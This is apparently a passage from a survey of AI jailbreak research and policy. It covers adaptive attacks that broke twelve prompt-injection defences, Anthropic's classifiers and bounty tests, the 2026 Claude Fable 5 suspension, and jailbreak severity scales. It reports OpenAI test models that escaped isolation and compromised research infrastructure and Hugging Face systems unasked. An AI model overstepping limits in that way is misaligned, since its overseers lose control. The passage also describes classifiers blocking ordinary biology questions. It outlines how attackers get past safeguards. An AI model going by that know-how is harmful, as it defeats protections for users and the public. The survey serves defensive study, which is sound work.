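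Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target, including GCG, because a new search for each target would have taken too much computation across so many combinations and requests. They also fixed the follow-up messages in advance, so the leaderboard did not measure the persistence that Conley and Chang studied. They tested models only through chat, without tools.

The omission matters most for the two models with no finds. Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to stop improving against the most robust targets, while adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against them. They present the leaderboard as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure. In their view, failing it shows that a model lacks safeguards other developers already use. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with AI companies, Davies reported that the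 team had jailbroken every frontier model it tried, although each new generation took much more work.

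## Defences tested by attackers who adapt (from 2023)

A fixed set of attacks can expose a bad defence, but a defence that stops all of them may still fail against a determined attacker, who will study it and look for whatever it misses. Researchers had learned this from image classifiers. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures. But when developers began adding defences to chatbots, most of them again tested against existing attacks.

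### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to add instructions to the prompt. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. In the email example, the model would receive the woman's request for a summary again after the bakery's newsletter.

Developers can also train the model on attacks that people or programs have found, pairing each with the answer the model should have given. This usually stops those attacks and close variants, but the model may still fail when the attacker changes the pretext. For example, a model that has learned not to give the pancake recipe to a user who claims to be a novelist may still give it to one who claims to be a food historian.

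Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training on two sets of text. On harmful text, training reduces

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

and on harmless text it reduces

‖h_old − h_new‖

where h_old and h_new are the model's activations for the same text before and after training. The first term turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction until the two are at right angles. The second keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. A model that has begun a harmful answer then tends to break down into nonsense. Ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, so circuit breakers should help more when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer.

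Filters, such as the safety classifiers described in the first section, don't change the model. A filter that checks answers can catch harmful text however the user disguised the request. But chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter has to check incomplete text.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Against most, they used a search program. A language model read some earlier attempts and their results and wrote eight new ones, a second model scored each from 1 to 10, and the cycle repeated for up to 800 queries. Against others, they trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning and gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

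The table gives the rates from the study's main chart, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, lists them.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weak attack | Automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by a search program | 0% | 99% |
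| Circuit breakers | Changes activations for harmful text | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on injections | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | 0% | 80% |
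| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%, and Data Sentinel's reported almost no missed attacks. The third column does not always match those figures because the researchers reran some of the fixed attacks. Their detailed results give 28% for Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the chart shows 0%. The tests differed between defences, so the rows are not a ranking.

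More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. This comparison favours people because their result pools the efforts of hundreds of contestants, while the program had a single run. Of the three contestants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

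Several defences also made the agent less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo with no defence, 59% with Model Armor, 58% with MELON, and 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but seems to have achieved this partly by blocking text that the agent needed.

### Why the fixed tests had misled

AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search program succeeded 75% of the time. A new defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly if tested on GPT-5 Mini with only the standard attack.

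Many developers had also built their defences around known attacks and then tested them on similar ones. Others had used optimisers such as GCG without adjusting them to the defence. The search program instead found attacks that broke the assumptions behind each design. Prompt sandwiching, for instance, is designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task, but many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step needed to finish the user's. Detectors tend to flag obvious attempts to take over, but many successful injections resembled routine office notices, which a detector can't block without blocking real notices too.

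MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacking program succeeded 76% of the time without information about that run and 95% of the time with it. A defence that depends on secrecy may therefore do well in its developer's tests but become less effective after publication.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) had already broken circuit breakers with a 100% success rate by changing the embeddings directly. Users can't make such changes by typing, and Schwinn cautioned that the result might not carry over to ordinary attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker later reached the same success rate against circuit breakers using text.

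Other tests had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues, who broke eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. In the 2026 *Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, fixed disguises almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded on about 11% of requests to Opus 4.8.

The 12 failures do not show that every kind of defence fails. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios. Simple software checks can also work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups designed to protect secrets, using an adaptive attacker. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself leaked. A filter in ordinary code, which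 checked replies before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This task was easier than most, because software can presumably compare a reply with a known secret, whereas no list of strings covers every dangerous answer about chemistry.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built filters for that harder job. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, and a way to train them without waiting for real attacks:

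1. People write a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, and a recipe for mustard gas is not.
2. A model without safety training writes requests across all these categories, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Programs translate and reword the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
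4. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.

To cover a new danger, the developer edits the constitution and generates new examples.

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Suppose it stops an answer at 0.5, and its estimates for a forbidden pancake recipe are 0.02 after "Certainly", 0.10 after "you will need" and 0.65 after "200 grams of flour". The user gets only the first few words. The classifier can't reverse a decision to stop, so the later part of training uses the highest estimate so far, which penalises a brief false alarm in a harmless answer.

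Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype protected by classifiers. The jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and submitted 113 reports, but nobody found a jailbreak that met this standard on all ten questions. Many of the best attempts exploited the grader instead of the classifiers, for example by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

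The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version to guard against chemical weapons misuse and tested it with automated attacks.

| | Without classifiers | With the lighter classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost | – | 23.7% more |

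The added refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. People spent the two months attacking a different version, so the strongest evidence of security is not for the system with the low refusal rate.

A public challenge in February 2025 then let anyone attack the method. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline-universal one, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

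The contestants had advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a product, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses.

### A cheaper successor

The 2025 output classifier checked the answer without the question. A sentence like "combine the first with the second and heat gently" might come from a recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and only the question shows which. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more computation, so they added a first check that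 needs less. The first check sends suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier instead of refusing them, so its false alarms use extra computation but don't by themselves cause refusals.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. It takes the target model's activations h after each token and computes

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned in training and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The target has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe also partly answers the argument that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it guards, because it uses the model's own representation of the text.

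The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did. An attacker therefore has to fool two fairly independent checks at once, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that this is harder than fooling one stronger check.

In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

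| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are certain, but the security gain is less so. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 high-risk jailbreaks, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The prizes and questions changed between tests, though, which may explain some of the difference.

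Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as a first for Anthropic's method, although nobody had found one for the 2025 prototype either, which refused 44% of traffic. The 2025 public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours would produce none about 63% of the time, so this result alone does not show that the new system is harder to break.

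Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version, using automated tools and much effort. Attackers have beaten other classifier systems too. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

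### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

A developer who expects some attacks to get through can set a classifier to block even requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous), and a jailbreak lowers the score of a dangerous request from 0.9 to 0.3. The jailbreak works if the developer blocks only requests that score above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stops it, but also blocks an innocent question that scores 0.2.

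Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too capable at hacking for general release, so the safeguards account for most of the difference in risk. The margin is also a buffer against attackers, because a weak jailbreak may unblock only tasks inside it. Anthropic classed the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension as a weak jailbreak of this kind.

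Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four classes. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block clearly criminal work, such as ransomware, and high-risk professional work, such as writing exploits, because they can't detect whether the user has permission. They also block much of the low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, as a safety margin. They are meant to allow ordinary tasks, such as debugging, but sometimes block those by mistake. After the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests.

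The safeguards' drawbacks were greatest in biology. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, they blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered them, and IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that an immunologist triggered them with standard cancer terms. Blocked requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so users usually got an answer, though a weaker one. The safeguards also distorted tests of ability. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that they lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

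One Anthropic safeguard at first secretly gave deliberately worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival models. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might get more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers, Fortune (2026) reported. Testers could mistake answers weakened by a hidden safeguard for a lack of ability in the model.

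Anthropic recovered some of the lost usefulness by rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Professional work such as virology and drug development remained blocked, because the same request could come from someone making a medicine or a weapon.

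### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones will flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 |

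Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and a classifier flags 95 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless sessions. About 98% of the flags are then false. If the developer cuts the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, there are still about 500 false flags, which is 84% of the total. Anthropic predicted at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions would trigger a diversion. If 5% of a million sessions did, and 100 of the million were harmful, at least 99.8% of the diversions would affect harmless users.

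A single flag is therefore a reasonable basis for sending a request to a weaker model, but a poor one for banning the user. Repeated flags can be less informative than they seem, because errors on the same user's requests are not independent. If they were, and each harmless request had a 0.5% chance of a flag, only about one harmless user in 70,000 would get three or more flags in ten requests. But a toxicology student who asks one suspicious-looking question after another may trigger the classifier as often as an attacker does.

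### Broken defences or costlier attacks

One reading of this evidence is that every defence eventually fails. All 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed, as did every model that Davies's team at UK AISI tested. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will find the rest, and worries that layers of defence give a false sense of security if someone can still get through every layer. On this reading, each new system will have a universal jailbreak, a clean test result will hold only until someone finds a better method, and automation will make attacks easy again.

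The other reading is that layered defences have made attacks substantially slower and more expensive, even if none is perfect. Davies reports that for some models, the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the gains were largest where developers had worked hardest. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance, which also suggests that deliberate work on safeguards produced the gains. FAR.AI's cost estimates, covered in the previous section, also support this reading. If it is right, the same skilled team should need more time and money for each new version, the jailbreaks it finds should become narrower, and criminals should turn to less protected models, such as open-weight ones, which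 Davies found about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The results for the 12 defences mostly support the first reading. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program typically needed 13 queries to break the undefended agent and between 14 and 46 to break the defended ones, a difference that would hardly deter an attacker. The safeguards that AI companies build around their own chatbots support the second reading, since skilled people needed hours or days to attack them. But progress has been uneven. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

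How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on the harm. An attacker can put the same injection on a thousand web pages and benefit from a few successes, so Willison's standard suits agents well. Building a weapon, however, takes many correct steps. In the prototype test, the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a process had ten steps, each with a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer independent of the others, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This overstates the protection, because real steps are not independent and partial answers can help, but a jailbreak that gets most questions answered is still much less useful for building a weapon than one that gets them all answered.

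The two readings differ most clearly on how automation will change the time and money an attack takes. Measuring this would require the same team to attack each new version with the best tools available at the time, and record the hours and money spent finding the first universal jailbreak. The published figures come from teams with different skills, questions and definitions of success. They support the claim that attacks have come to take more time and money since 2023, but can't yet show whether this increase will last as automated attacks improve.

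## Red teaming as a condition of release (from 2023)

In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would red-team new models before release. The promise was voluntary and set no pass mark, so a company that found serious failures could still release the model.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 made part of this promise mandatory. It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. The flaws included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse, which made the definition much wider than the one many security professionals use. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the results of its red teaming to the government, but the order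 did not require those results to be good. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover from August 2026.

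The Act doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many hours to test or what failure rate is acceptable. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, fills some of these gaps. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for evaluators and can't find any. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the code. In it, an imaginary developer identifies and analyses risks, then makes the most important decision itself, which is whether those risks are acceptable.

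California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to what extent they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit both the Californian law and the European code.

### Government testers

The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, now called UK AISI and CAISI. By agreement with developers, both test models before release, but neither can block a release. In November 2024 they published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. The American testers could routinely get around the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, and the model stayed on sale.

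The Trump administration later returned to testing, with hacking as its main concern. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies until August 1 to set up a voluntary review of models before release. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, the order also required classified benchmarks to determine which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had finalised the framework, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

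A benchmark of hacking skill measures what a model can do, but a criminal's ability to misuse that skill also depends on the model's safeguards. The voluntary framework came too late to settle how strong those safeguards must be. The government had already taken a model offline over that question in June.

### Security theatre and the case for compulsory tests

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the survey of six exercises mentioned earlier, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that exercises differed in their purpose, the version of the system attacked, the testers and their resources, and what the organisers did with the results. The purpose was often vague. They accepted that red teaming might work well in private, but argued that companies and governments came close to "security theatre" when they presented it as a cure for every risk. The term means measures that make people feel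 safer without making them much safer.

Their criticism applies especially to legal duties. If a law requires a developer to red-team its model but says nothing more, the developer could hire five people for an afternoon, write down what they found, release the model the next day and truthfully announce that it had been red-teamed as the law required. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The answers would at least make it easy to recognise an exercise this minimal.

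The case for compulsory testing starts from the fact that safety testing is mostly private, against standards developers set themselves, and that they need not publish the results, as Homeland Security News Wire points out. The article describes a pilot benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, in which almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing an attack. CAISI's agreements with the main developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they might not cover requests for help with more ordinary attacks.

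Voluntary testing also tends to miss the developers that need it most, because those with poor safeguards have the least reason to invite testers in. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends on its weakest models, because an attacker who fails with one model can move to another. Some developers want rules for everyone. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release and to enact safety and security requirements.

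The same document describes a risk that compulsory testing could increase. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability in internal tests. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A law requiring more such tests would also need to require secure places to run them.

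I don't think Feffer, Sinha and colleagues' criticism is an argument against compulsory testing as such.

This is an argument against vague duties, but a specific duty could name the harms to test for, the access testers get and the result that would stop a release. None of the American measures named such a result, and in June 2026 the government had to decide about a single model without that standard.

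### Claude Fable 5, June 9 to July 1, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 complied with none of another partner's single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, whether the partner asked plainly or used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

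The announcement also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Even without that result, 1,000 hours with no universal jailbreak would be moderate evidence, because at the rate of the 2025 public challenge on chemical weapons, testers would find none in that time about three times in four.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, so it did not contradict the earlier tests, which had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks.

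On June 12, an export control order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

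Accounts differ on how Amazon's finding reached the government. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* presents it as a warning from Amazon. CyberScoop, a security news site, describes a threat intelligence report that alarmed the administration. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of a report. These accounts leave open whether Amazon meant to trigger government action. The question is awkward because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to its models and belongs to Glasswing.

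Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On June 12 it said that a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code only in its June 30 account, after spending two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. That review may explain the difference.

### The government's concern

The order cited national security, but the letter gave no details. According to Windows Report, officials chose export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable 5 could return to general release.

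Officials had serious reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 was the same model with filters. If an ordinary request could get past one filter, officials might reasonably have suspected that a slightly cleverer one would get past the rest. They also had to decide within days, while hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

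Export controls were poorly suited to this danger because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover. The order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

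Officials also reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Testing could never show that a developer had met this requirement, because finding no bypass shows only that any remaining ones are not easy to find. The requirement would also have kept every comparable model off the market, since UK AISI's testers had bypassed the safeguards of every frontier model they tried.

### Anthropic's reply

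In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted the order but disputed the reason for it. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that this should not be enough to recall a product. It said that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases.

Anthropic had never promised perfect safeguards. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and probably universal ones eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to develop, and to detect and shut down any that succeeded. To help with this, it had begun keeping all customer data from the two models for 30 days, which it knew some business customers would dislike.

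The company's best evidence came later, when it gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If these results are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

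Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its own technical account. Techzine nevertheless agreed that the bypass was minor at most, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics. The dispute is partly about words because of Anthropic's safety margin: Amazon did get past a safeguard, but what it reached may not have needed safeguarding.

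Anthropic wanted a statute that would let the government block the release of unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

Fable 5 returned with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so Fable 5 can still find the same vulnerabilities if a request gets through. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, can find them too, so the fix probably made little difference to an attacker.

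According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding does not readily explain why the suspension or the repair was needed, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap in one place. Officials ultimately accepted safeguards that people could still bypass, whatever they had first demanded.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American statute required such approval. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in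 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Other companies noticed, and Techzine reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad Amazon's finding was. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for two decades to rate how severe flaws are, which helps companies decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a similar common scale.

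In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for work at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences.
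- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work can score 0.

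The sum gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If one more point on any axis triples it, for example, two more points make a jailbreak nine times as serious, whichever axes they come from. But a well-known jailbreak that anyone can use on any target would score high even if it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic therefore assigns CJS-0 whenever the capability gain is zero.

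A jailbreak's severity rating depends partly on what other tools can already find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a vast number of programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, and this jailbreak would rate as severe. If the same jailbreak got the model to do the same thing today, it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

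Amazon's technique would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic's retests are right, even though it was apparently a three-word prompt that anyone could think of. If Fable 5 had found flaws that other models missed, the prompt's simplicity would have raised the score. The dispute of June 2026 would therefore have depended almost entirely on the capability gain, and measuring that requires running other models on the same task. Officials could have used the scale to decide what to ask the developer, but not to judge whether to trust the answer.

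An older formula treats reach in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays for reports of jailbreaks, scores a technique as

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargeting + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first two terms are the shares of vendors and models affected. Retargeting is the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and fidelity measures the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. A technique that worked on every model would get 4 points for that alone. On Anthropic's scale, working on every model could lower the score, since an attacker who can get the same help from many models gains little from one more. 0DIN's formula suits a bounty programme meant to reward widely useful discoveries, while Anthropic's scale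 suits a decision about whether one model adds to the danger.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, suspects that Anthropic was involved but found no confirmation.

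| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the attacker | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| Likelihood of use | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4: expert-level help with severe consequences | 3: about as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
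| Final rating | Five levels, from informational to critical | Low to critical |

The ceiling may be the most important difference. With it, a well-known trick that gives attackers little benefit should not get a high rating just because it is easy to use. The Forum also defines the top score for scope more concretely. A jailbreak gets that score if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

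Both scales compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already get, and that baseline moves. A jailbreak that lets a model flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain in the Forum's version, because criminals can already buy that service. The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean the jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should still handle such cases through their ordinary policies. As freely available models improve, more jailbreaks will score zero while the damage they can do stays the same or grows. The ratings are therefore more useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than for judging how much danger the public faces.

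The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will try the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. Both scales cover only hacking, so there is still no shared rating for biological weapons jailbreaks.

### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually tell the maker, wait a few months for a fix and then publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that no such system exists for jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard described earlier and tests models for several developers.

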